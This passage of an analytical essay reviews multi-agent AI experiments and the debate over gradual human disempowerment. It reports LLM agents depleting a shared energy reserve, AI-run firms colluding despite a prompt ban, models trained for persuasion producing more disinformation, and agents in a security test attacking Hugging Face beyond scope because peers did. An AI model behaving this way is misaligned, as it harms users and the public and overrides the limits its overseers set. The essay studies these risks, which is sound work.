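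This is the best result so far for the defenders. Changing the agents' roles fixed teams that instructing each agent separately had not fixed, and a researcher would not have suspected the problem from a payoff table without an added assumption. The result also supports Gilbert's view that roles can matter more than particular agents, since the same model behaves differently when it is the safety lead. But Srinivasan and colleagues took the explanation from social psychology, where it dates from 1968, and from studies of organisations that failed. Critch's concept could have led a researcher to look at roles, but it wouldn't have helped them identify which role was missing.

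### Four agents and one reserve

Incentive analysis is more commonly applied to cases where each agent looks after itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, four copies of a model each manage an electricity user that generates some power by day and needs more at night. After using its own power, each user is 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short, or 11 kWh in total. The agents can draw this from a shared reserve, buy it from the grid or do without some of it. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity on throughout the run, and warns that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what everyone gets later. It doesn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve, and they can't communicate.

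The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. The experiment varies only the regrowth rate. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full level, as an average proportion over 24 rounds. The last two columns come from a calculation in which four users each choose the best policy for themselves, given what the others do.

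| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Patient users (calculated) | Less patient users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could refill as fast as they needed, and overdrew it when it couldn't. At the slowest refill rate, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty. Ignoring wear on the battery, the agents could have prevented this by giving up only 1.83 kWh a round between them, or less than 5% of what each uses at night.

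Over the first 12 rounds, the GPT agents asked for only 4% more than the fastest possible regrowth. But the shortfall grows as the reserve shrinks, because a reserve that is a quarter full regrows by only 6.9 kWh a round, compared with the maximum of 9.17. Critch's example of tightly coupled systems has similar feedback, in which one deviation leads to a larger one.

A commons model, in which each user keeps the benefit of a withdrawal and all users share the loss, predicts the direction of this result, but it needs an assumption about patience to predict the result itself. The calculation gives each round a weight of 0.95 times the previous one for patient users and 0.90 for less patient ones, so electricity ten rounds away counts for 60% or 35% as much as electricity now. Patient users preserve the reserve even though each cares only about itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude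 that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion. The agents behaved like users with a weight of 0.90 to 0.92, but that estimate comes from fitting the model to the outcome, and the agents had received no such weight. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

Replacing one company's model with another's did not prevent the depletion, which is some support for calling the process agent-agnostic, although the three models may simply share the same weaknesses. Letting the models reason for longer at the slowest regrowth rate cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10, so changing only the agents removed most of the harm in Gemini's case. The shortfalls of GPT and Grok hardly changed.

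The harm also fell on the agents' own users. At the slowest rate, over 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run, after they had drained the reserve. This doesn't prove that any one agent served its user badly, because if the other three are going to empty the reserve anyway, an agent that holds back may only leave more for them.

The energy experiment tested no remedy, but *Institutional AI* (2026), an earlier experiment also by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, compared two remedies for collusion. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, knowing that prices fall as output rises. Without either remedy, they often divided the market between them to keep prices high, and severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. A public set of rules, with penalties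 enforced by a separate program, cut severe collusion to 5.6% (five of 90 runs).

In this experiment, changing the rules clearly worked better than instructing the agents. But the comparison is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because an agent that reads a ban and colludes anyway isn't doing what the ban's writer wants. The experiment shows that enforcement works on disobedient agents, but it doesn't show that obedient ones would have colluded. Penalties that make collusion unprofitable are also mechanism design, like the charge on firms that drop human review.

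### Learning to win

In those experiments the models stayed the same throughout. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how competition affects the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated readers, played by another AI model, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning versions. In a second form of training, the writing models also learned to predict what the readers had thought of each version.

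The models were prompted to be truthful. Another AI model checked the messages for harmful content before and after training, and people validated its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem for the second form of training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
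| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The figure that attracts most attention, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task.

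Economists would expect the general direction of these results. If readers can't check a claim, a false one that pleases them wins as easily as a true one, and the harm falls on customers and the public. El and Zou make this argument, note that economists call this outcome a market failure, and recommend incentives that make companies bear the social costs. This economic argument doesn't explain why Llama's posts improved.

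The result also resembles Alchian's account of surviving firms, which look far-sighted because the others have closed. Nobody asked for deception, but the training kept whatever won. This supports Critch's worry that competition can erode alignment, so that a company that starts with an honest model may end up with a dishonest one. However, each message competed against another version from the same writer. A company with no rivals would get much the same effect if it tuned its advertising on customers' choices, so the experiment concerns selection more than interaction between agents.

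Deception also seems to have contributed little to the models' success. After training, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons, a gain of six points over an even split, with both simulated and human readers. Misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points, which would explain about a twentieth of the gain even if every additional false pitch turned a loss into a win. For Qwen's social media posts, disinformation could explain up to two fifths of the gain. Unless the checks missed a lot of milder exaggeration, a seller could filter out the false pitches and keep nearly all of its advantage. The alignment tax in this market (the advantage lost by keeping pitches honest) would then be small, and competition would give companies only a weak reason to allow deception.

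### Does alignment add up?

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned group. Several other recent papers make the same claim more generally. In a companion paper to the collusion experiment, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. They want to treat AI safety as a mechanism design problem, so like Critch in 2021, they make the defenders' claim and look to economics for the remedy.

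*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system can make things worse when others adapt to it. In its opening example, AI booking assistants reserve tables they may not need, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables are empty. The argument is about which of several equilibria a society ends up in, so it also uses the vocabulary of game theory.

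*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful of these papers for Critch's concept because it proposes a method. Researchers would write down the rules by which one agent's output reaches another, such as who can see what and who acts first, and then vary them one at a time. If a harmful pattern disappears when a rule changes, that rule is probably part of the cause. In a simulated news feed, for example, researchers can change the number of likes on a story separately from its position to see which makes agents crowd onto the same stories. A good explanation should reproduce the pattern, identify the process behind it and fit evidence from real systems. The energy experiment reproduces the pattern but does not identify the process, since several processes could have drained the reserve.

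A serious limitation of all these claims is that the experiments behind them don't establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Großmann (2026), who argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that aligned agents can form harmful groups and cites Shen and colleagues among the evidence, acknowledges this about all the studies he reviews. It is also true of the energy, collusion and sales experiments. A critic can argue that the agents in every experiment already had flaws, and that the single-agent tests were too easy to reveal them. Christiano said much the same about the machines in the production web.

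Großmann also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a bad outcome as proof of misalignment. An AI that had invented the architecture of today's language models in 2000 would have been doing what people wanted at the time, even if the invention later caused great harm. Researchers have to decide what counts as aligned before they look at the result. Otherwise "misaligned" becomes a label for anything that goes wrong, and critics make the same complaint about Critch's term.

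One reply is that alignment should include behaviour in groups. An assistant that says nothing when it sees a colleague's code recommending false stories is not doing what its user wants, even if the code was not its job. Großmann agrees that this extension is important, but he thinks that making it concedes his point. If a model needs a separate test for groups, then passing the first test did not show that it would behave well in them, and the same problem will return when the group deals with other groups, institutions and the public.

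His answer is right about testing. A company that has tested a model only by itself doesn't know how a team of copies will behave, as the sepsis results show. His answer is less convincing about what alignment can achieve, because a single model may be able to learn to behave well in a group, just as one driver can learn to drive in traffic. Opus 4.5, a newer model, behaved much better in some groups with no change to the groups themselves.

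Both readings can fit a single event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Großmann, one of them noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent was misaligned, because it knew what its developers wanted and went ahead anyway, but it gave the group's behaviour as its reason.

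### An experiment to separate the two readings

A decisive experiment would first specify what the user wants. The sepsis task doesn't, because it sets two goals that can't both be met and leaves out how many missed cases a given saving is worth. Once the goal is clear, researchers could record what each agent saw and was allowed to do at every step, and judge its actions on that basis alone. An agent is at least partly at fault if it knew about the harm, had the authority to stop it and did nothing. If no agent ever had both the knowledge and the authority, the fault lies with how the team divided them.

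Srinivasan and colleagues came close to this by separating two stages at which a team can fail. A team may never run the finished classifier and so never discover the missed cases, or it may discover them and not act. They found that teams did worse than single agents at both stages, so each reading has some support. Failures at the first stage are harder to assign to either reading, because an agent that cared enough about the patients might have looked for problems outside its own module.

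The second half of the experiment would train a model to notice and correct harm in teams, then test it in kinds of groups it had not been trained in. If it behaved well there too, developers could build good group conduct into each agent, and the critics would be right that better alignment is enough. If the gap came back with every new kind of group, and only new roles or rules closed it, the defenders would be right. The evidence so far is mixed. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on sepsis, but Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all had large gaps in the later study, which used somewhat different teams.

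The energy reserve would be easier to test, because the behavior of patient, self-interested users has already been calculated and could be programmed. Four such programs should keep the reserve healthy. Researchers could replace the programs with language models one at a time and see how many it takes to drain the reserve. They could also keep four language models and change a rule, for instance by letting the agents see each other's withdrawals or agree on a limit. If the patient programs succeed under the original rules, the rules alone don't cause the depletion. If the language models succeed once they can agree on a limit, changing the rules can also prevent depletion, without better agents.

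## The dispute over gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the fullest recent argument that aligned parts can add up to a harmful whole, in this case an entire society. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in ability or AI systems conspiring to seize power. Co-author David Krueger had previously objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.

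*Gradual Disempowerment* names Critch's production web among its forerunners and extends the idea from companies to culture and government. It also quotes a 2024 post in which Critch gave a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar race to the bottom at 10% or more.

### Why institutions serve people

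Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. They call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions depend on their work, taxes and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

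In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and wages have stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others, but AI may be able to do the new tasks too. Companies without close human oversight then outcompete those that insist on it, as in the production web. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to replace them. Once wages disappear, so does the spending that steers production towards what people want.

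Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that relies on something like oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens, and can therefore ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with an automated police force, would need its citizens even less.

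The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be, because a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if the people who adopted it did badly. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce.

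Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

### How a farmer could lose a farm

Critch's stories never explained why farmland that people own and need would end up under factories. Rising prices are one explanation. Suppose a hectare earns a farmer £1,000 a year and is worth £20,000, and the farmer pays a property tax of 1%, or £200. If AI companies want the land for data centres and its price rises to £2 million, the tax rises to £20,000. That is 20 times what the land earns him, so he has to sell even if he wants to keep farming.

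A co-author gave a similar example when discussing the paper. In it, monkeys own a forest beside a city, and some of the humans in the city faithfully represent them. Companies keep bidding for the land and governments keep taxing it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

This provides the feedback that Critch left out, but it is ordinary economics, and many American states already address it by taxing farmland on its value for farming instead of its market price. The farmer who sells also has £2 million, which can buy a great deal of food unless so many other farmers have sold that food is scarce.

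### When one remedy weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can harm each other through the same connections that people usually expect to keep them in check. People expect the state to regulate markets and public opinion to restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "shifted burdens", where using one institution to repair another leaves the first more exposed.

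Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The government no longer relies on citizens for revenue, so it has lost a reason to listen to them, and their dependence on its payments gives it more power over them. Letting the state control what AI systems publish has a similar drawback, since officials would then influence what voters hear about the officials.

Someone who modelled only the labour market might recommend the payments and miss this effect, so the effect is the paper's best candidate for a prediction that simpler incentive models don't make. But political scientists had already studied how a government's source of revenue affects its behaviour, and Kulveit and colleagues draw on that work.

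They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because each system could follow its instructions while civilisation drifted away from human interests. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario, even if researchers succeed in aligning AI to its users and developers.

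### Shares and taxes

In the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI risk researcher Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with nearly all the power. He accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people would still own the machines and that aligned AIs could invest on their behalf.

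People as a whole needn't lose income if AI drives wages to zero, but the result could be very unequal. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. AI then raises output to 1,000, and wages fall to zero. If people own all the capital, their total income rises tenfold, and a 6% tax would replace all the lost wages. Without the tax, people who own no capital would have no income.

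AIs might own property or earn wages themselves. Davidson thinks competition would hold those wages down because companies can quickly make more copies of an AI. Each AI would then spend nearly everything it earned on the computing power it runs on. Governments could also tax its wages at more than 50%. A defender of the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition would push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and invest the difference. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall quite as low as the cost of computing power.

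Kulveit replied to Davidson that it is hard to own a share of an economy that is changing so fast. Suppose an index fund holds every company on the stock market, and these companies make up 99% of the value of all businesses, with private AI companies making up the other 1%. If the listed companies double in value while the private ones grow 1,800-fold, the fund's investors are twice as rich but own only about 10% of the total.

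A commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that the restriction also shuts out AIs, so it explains how insiders get richer than everyone else but not how AIs would get richer than insiders.

Kulveit's other objection is that shares and taxes both depend on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. The commenter standing in for Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner without her pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the pensioner's position.

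To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. A government can end an annual payment by leaving it out of the next budget, but to stop these returns it would have to confiscate people's capital or tax it away, which a determined government could still do. The idea of a shifted burden is a reason to prefer his scheme to an annual payment, so here the paper's description affects the choice of remedy.

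### Kings who reign but don't rule

Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership or office will continue to bring real power. For example, Britain's kings once had a good deal of say over tax revenue. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has almost no say over the money it collects.

A commenter disputed that English kings lost their power gradually through institutional drift. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up power peacefully after seeing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, more than it resembles gradual disempowerment.

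The same commenter thought culture might be a closer parallel. The French court read Voltaire although he was hostile to its interests, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could remove that scarcity. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing articles and videos, those systems' output might be about as entertaining as the rest, and audiences could choose the side they preferred.

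Kulveit and colleagues cite another historical case, from Beren Millidge, in which England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out much richer. This is good evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats who lost their influence mostly did not go hungry. People also still needed one another's work, a condition that AI would change.

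### Advisers nobody listens to

Davidson's hardest question is how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if AI were aligned. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each would have a truthful, superhuman adviser to warn them of what was coming. Shulman made much the same argument against Critch in 2021.

Kulveit asks whom such an adviser would serve. If a government's AIs serve the government as an institution, the people at the top may end up signing whatever the AIs prepare. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes something close to a dictatorship, which its institutions and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AIs' goals, and why AIs loyal to a state wouldn't pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people.

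Others doubted that leaders would take good advice. One commenter asked why leaders so often appoint bad advisers now, and cited what the researcher Steve Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI built to satisfy foolish preferences doesn't make those preferences wise. Davidson thought this argument was more plausible for a gradual loss of influence than for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

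A co-author suggested that leaders might understand the warning and go ahead anyway. Someone could accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it likes. Each person who accepts gains an advantage in the meantime, which puts pressure on the rest to accept too. The AI never disobeys anyone in this scenario, so it is a real objection to the view that obedient machines are enough. But the scenario requires a large share of powerful people to care little about what happens after the hundred years, including people who might expect AI-designed medicine to keep them alive that long.

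Other critics wrote that an AI acting purely as an extension of its user would solve the problem directly. One co-author disagreed, but was not certain, and thought the answer depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Superhuman diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also compete to make irreversible threats first, or refuse to share power because they foresaw that sharing it would weaken their side later. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, since the experiments with groups of AI agents mostly used simpler tasks.

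Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and governments prefer AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, or that nothing can be done, and nobody hears an effective warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But he wrote that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that companies could always keep honest models for their own use. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

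Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit said his argument holds if alignment means doing what the developer wants and approves of, and resolving conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but not if it means carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson found the distinction useful, but said that even under the first definition he would worry much more about AI that seeks power.

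### Everyone or almost everyone

Several readers thought the paper actually described a concentration of power. One asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI in charge rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. This reader wrote that if governments were building gold statues of AI gods while voters starved, a politician could surely win an election by promising to stop.

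A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any dramatic breakdown, but expected the most important question to be whether AIs get legal rights. If AIs can own property and keep their earnings, Davidson's assumption that all capital income goes to people no longer holds. The co-author also said that gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it raises the risk of an AI takeover, much as a race between companies does. This claim is more modest than the paper's and harder to dispute.

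*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, uses incentives alone to explain how AI would concentrate power. Its name echoes the "resource curse", economists' term for the bad government that often accompanies oil wealth. Part of the series began as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do. The essay argues that such AI makes human work less important than factories, data centres and other capital. As a result, it argues, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already have power become more effective and harder to remove.

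This argument needs few assumptions. Suppose a selfish government spends £1,000 a year on a citizen's schooling and health care because the work this makes possible brings in £1,500 in extra tax, a gain of £500. If AI makes that work worthless, the extra tax falls to zero and the government saves £1,000 by stopping. Replacing the minister with another selfish one would not change this, nor would giving the minister a more faithful AI. A government that has to win elections may keep paying, so the outcome depends on whether elections still matter. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil income, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

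Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, the essay is mainly concerned with humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people. But the incentives it describes leave somebody in power, because a minister who saves £1,000 has no reason to give up office. To conclude that everybody loses power, one must also explain why the winners couldn't or wouldn't stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers competition and cultural change as explanations, and critics found this part of its argument the least convincing.

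### A cost paid once or for ever

Competition is a stronger explanation if keeping AI aligned always takes extra resources. A critic of the paper described two AI companies, A and B. A is willing to let its AIs hold power, while B wants its people to stay in control. Each company is equally likely to start ahead, by up to three months. If alignment is already solved, B's AIs can compete as hard as A's and still follow B's instructions on how to use what they gain, so B wins about half the time.

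If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it. B then has a one in three chance of winning, because it wins only if it began more than a month ahead. If the month's work has an even chance of success, the chance that B's people keep control is one in six. That is a third of the earlier chance, but the critic's point was that B takes this loss only once.

A co-author seemed to expect every new generation of AI to need further work to keep it aligned. The table compares the two views. In it, A doubles in size every year, and B either loses one month at the start or always grows 5% more slowly.

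| Years | B's size compared with A's, after one month's delay | B's size compared with A's, if it always grows 5% more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 71% |
| 50 | 94% | 18% |
| 100 | 94% | 3% |

A one-off cost leaves B nearly as large as A, unless the first company to finish takes everything, whereas a permanent cost of the same modest size eventually makes B irrelevant. Davidson doubts that the cost would last, because millions of AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed would have years to reduce it. He acknowledges that alignment might stay hard as AI does more complicated things.

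The critic also distinguished the cost of keeping people alive from the cost of keeping them employed. The critic estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of GDP today and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. Someone replied that maintaining today's living standards would take about 100% of today's GDP, though that share would also shrink with growth. The same person then compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person and five AI workers, the other employs ten AI workers, and investors choose the second. The critic didn't dispute this. The example shows that people may lose their jobs quickly, but the second company's profits could still go to human shareholders.

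In the exchange with Davidson, a co-author said that the "true objection" was an expectation of extreme trade-offs between safety and performance. In that scenario, researchers might know how to align AI, but competitive pressure would stop companies from doing it. The 2021 argument about the production web ended on much the same issue.

### What economists hold fixed

Kulveit (2026) thinks the economic reply takes too much for granted. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he argues that most economic modelling of a world with AGI is irrelevant or misleading because of assumptions so familiar that economists don't state them. He says the mathematics is usually right.

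One such assumption is that only people consume. If AIs own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too. Economists also usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable and formed outside the model. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents, who can change what she wants by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. He suggests that this would change economics, and that imagining a macroeconomics of children aged ten and under shows why. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults might need similar protection.

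Property rights are another assumption. A property right is often a row in a database, and it lasts only as long as a state is willing and able to enforce it. The distinction between labour and capital may also fail, because companies could own and copy an AI that made decisions and learned new jobs. A tractor makes few decisions and can't learn a new job, while a worker does both but can't be owned or copied.

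Kulveit's clearest example is comparative advantage, the principle that people who are worse at everything can still find work because the better workers are busy elsewhere. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. But if the surgeon could copy herself for a few pence, she would have a copy do the typing. The secretary could then charge no more than the copy costs, which Kulveit says might be 10,000 times less than the minimum wage. Even at that wage, the trouble of dealing with a slow human may be reason enough not to hire one.

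This is a good criticism of anyone who cites comparative advantage to show that wages will stay high. But Restrepo (2025) gets the same result from a formal economic model. In the model, as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce the work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. Economic analysis can therefore explain this outcome if its models allow human work to be copied.

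Kulveit also warns that the more assumptions an analysis depends on, the less likely they are all to hold. In Kulveit's example, ten assumptions that each have a 60% chance of being right all hold only 0.6% of the time. This figure assumes that they are independent. The chance is higher, possibly as high as 60%, if the assumptions tend to be true together, as those about property rights and stable government probably do.

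### Two examples and the replies

In a footnote, Kulveit names two examples of what he is criticising. The first is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The same rough calculation would give 25% if AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost. Acemoglu's estimate is small because of the numbers he used, and it covers the effects of AI over ten years, not a world with AGI. Kulveit's complaint applies better to readers who use the estimate as a guide to such a world.

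The second is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which the economist Philip Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly all wealth will eventually belong to those who were richest at the start and their heirs, and that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent this. Kulveit objects that the paper assumes people will continue to own and control the machines. In the comments on his essay, he put the chance that the papers' unstated assumptions hold at around one in a thousand for Acemoglu's and one in a hundred for Trammell's.

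One reader agreed that choosing assumptions is the important part, but was disappointed not to see a model whose conclusions fail. For instance, forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking share for labour seem to hold even if some consumers are AIs. Another reader said the objections to Trammell amounted to saying that AI might be misaligned and that laws and markets might break down, and a short disclaimer could cover both.

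Kulveit replied that it also matters what an AI is aligned to. Suppose a philanthropist sets up a foundation, run by AIs, to advance science. The AIs keep its patents and reinvest all its earnings. They are doing exactly what the founder asked, and Trammell's accounting treats their wealth as human wealth, but no human receives the income or decides how to use it.

How much this matters depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose the foundation starts with 1% of all wealth, everyone earns 10% a year on their wealth, and everyone but the foundation spends a fifth of their returns. The foundation would then own half of all wealth after about 250 years, or after about 44 years if returns were 100% a year. The foundation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that alignment keeps wealth in human hands, but its share grows slowly unless AI makes the economy grow extremely fast. A change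 in the rules could also stop its share from growing. American law already requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year.

Economists gave Kulveit some support. One who works on AI commented on the essay that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and that publishing on the subject is "a nightmare". Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, says that in two years of working on the economics of AI he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Another commenter said that economists also neglect market power, since most models assume that no company is large enough to set prices, even though only a few companies make advanced chips.

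### Different explanations or different assumptions

Most of this dispute is about what to include in a model. Kulveit advises economists to include more variables or to state more clearly where a model stops applying. He points them to existing economic work on families and on how preferences form. He also says the economist Anton Korinek avoids the mistakes he criticises. The organisers of a workshop on life after AGI published Korinek's lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, with strong praise.

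*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on Korinek too. Its most definite illustration, a graph based on his simulations with Donghyun Suh, shows wages rising for a while as AI spreads and then collapsing before machines can do everything. Without that model, the paper would claim that people will lose economic influence but give little indication of when. The rest of the paper proposes measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but doesn't specify what values would show that disempowerment had begun.

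*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual human disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society where most people had lost their incomes might have trouble sustaining all three. A deep slump would delay the replacement of workers and give governments time to respond.

One of Kulveit's points goes beyond adding variables. Market models assume that the participants can be counted, but AI systems can copy, split and merge. In the game about human review of loans, both firms drop review and earn 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would earn if both kept it. Suppose both firms use copies of the same AI, and each copy knows that the other will reason exactly as it does. If a copy treats the two decisions as one, it compares 3 for keeping review with 2 for dropping it, and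 keeps it. Decision theorists disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, but an AI that used it would reverse the standard result without any change to the payoffs. The two copies could also use the same reasoning to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

This is close to what the disappointed reader asked for, a familiar conclusion that fails once AI changes who the participants are. But it doesn't favour Critch's concept over incentive analysis, because his definition also depends on telling agents apart. We can say that a process continued without the original agent only if we know that its replacement is a different agent.

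Changing preferences cause a similar problem, because whether a missed agreement counts as a bargaining failure depends on what people want. If AI companions gradually persuade people not to mind losing influence, an economist who takes their preferences as given will find no failure. Kulveit and colleagues can still say that something has gone wrong, because they compare what people get with what those people would have wanted without the persuasion. An economist could make the same comparison by modeling how preferences form, but would first need a reason to think the preferences had changed for the worse.
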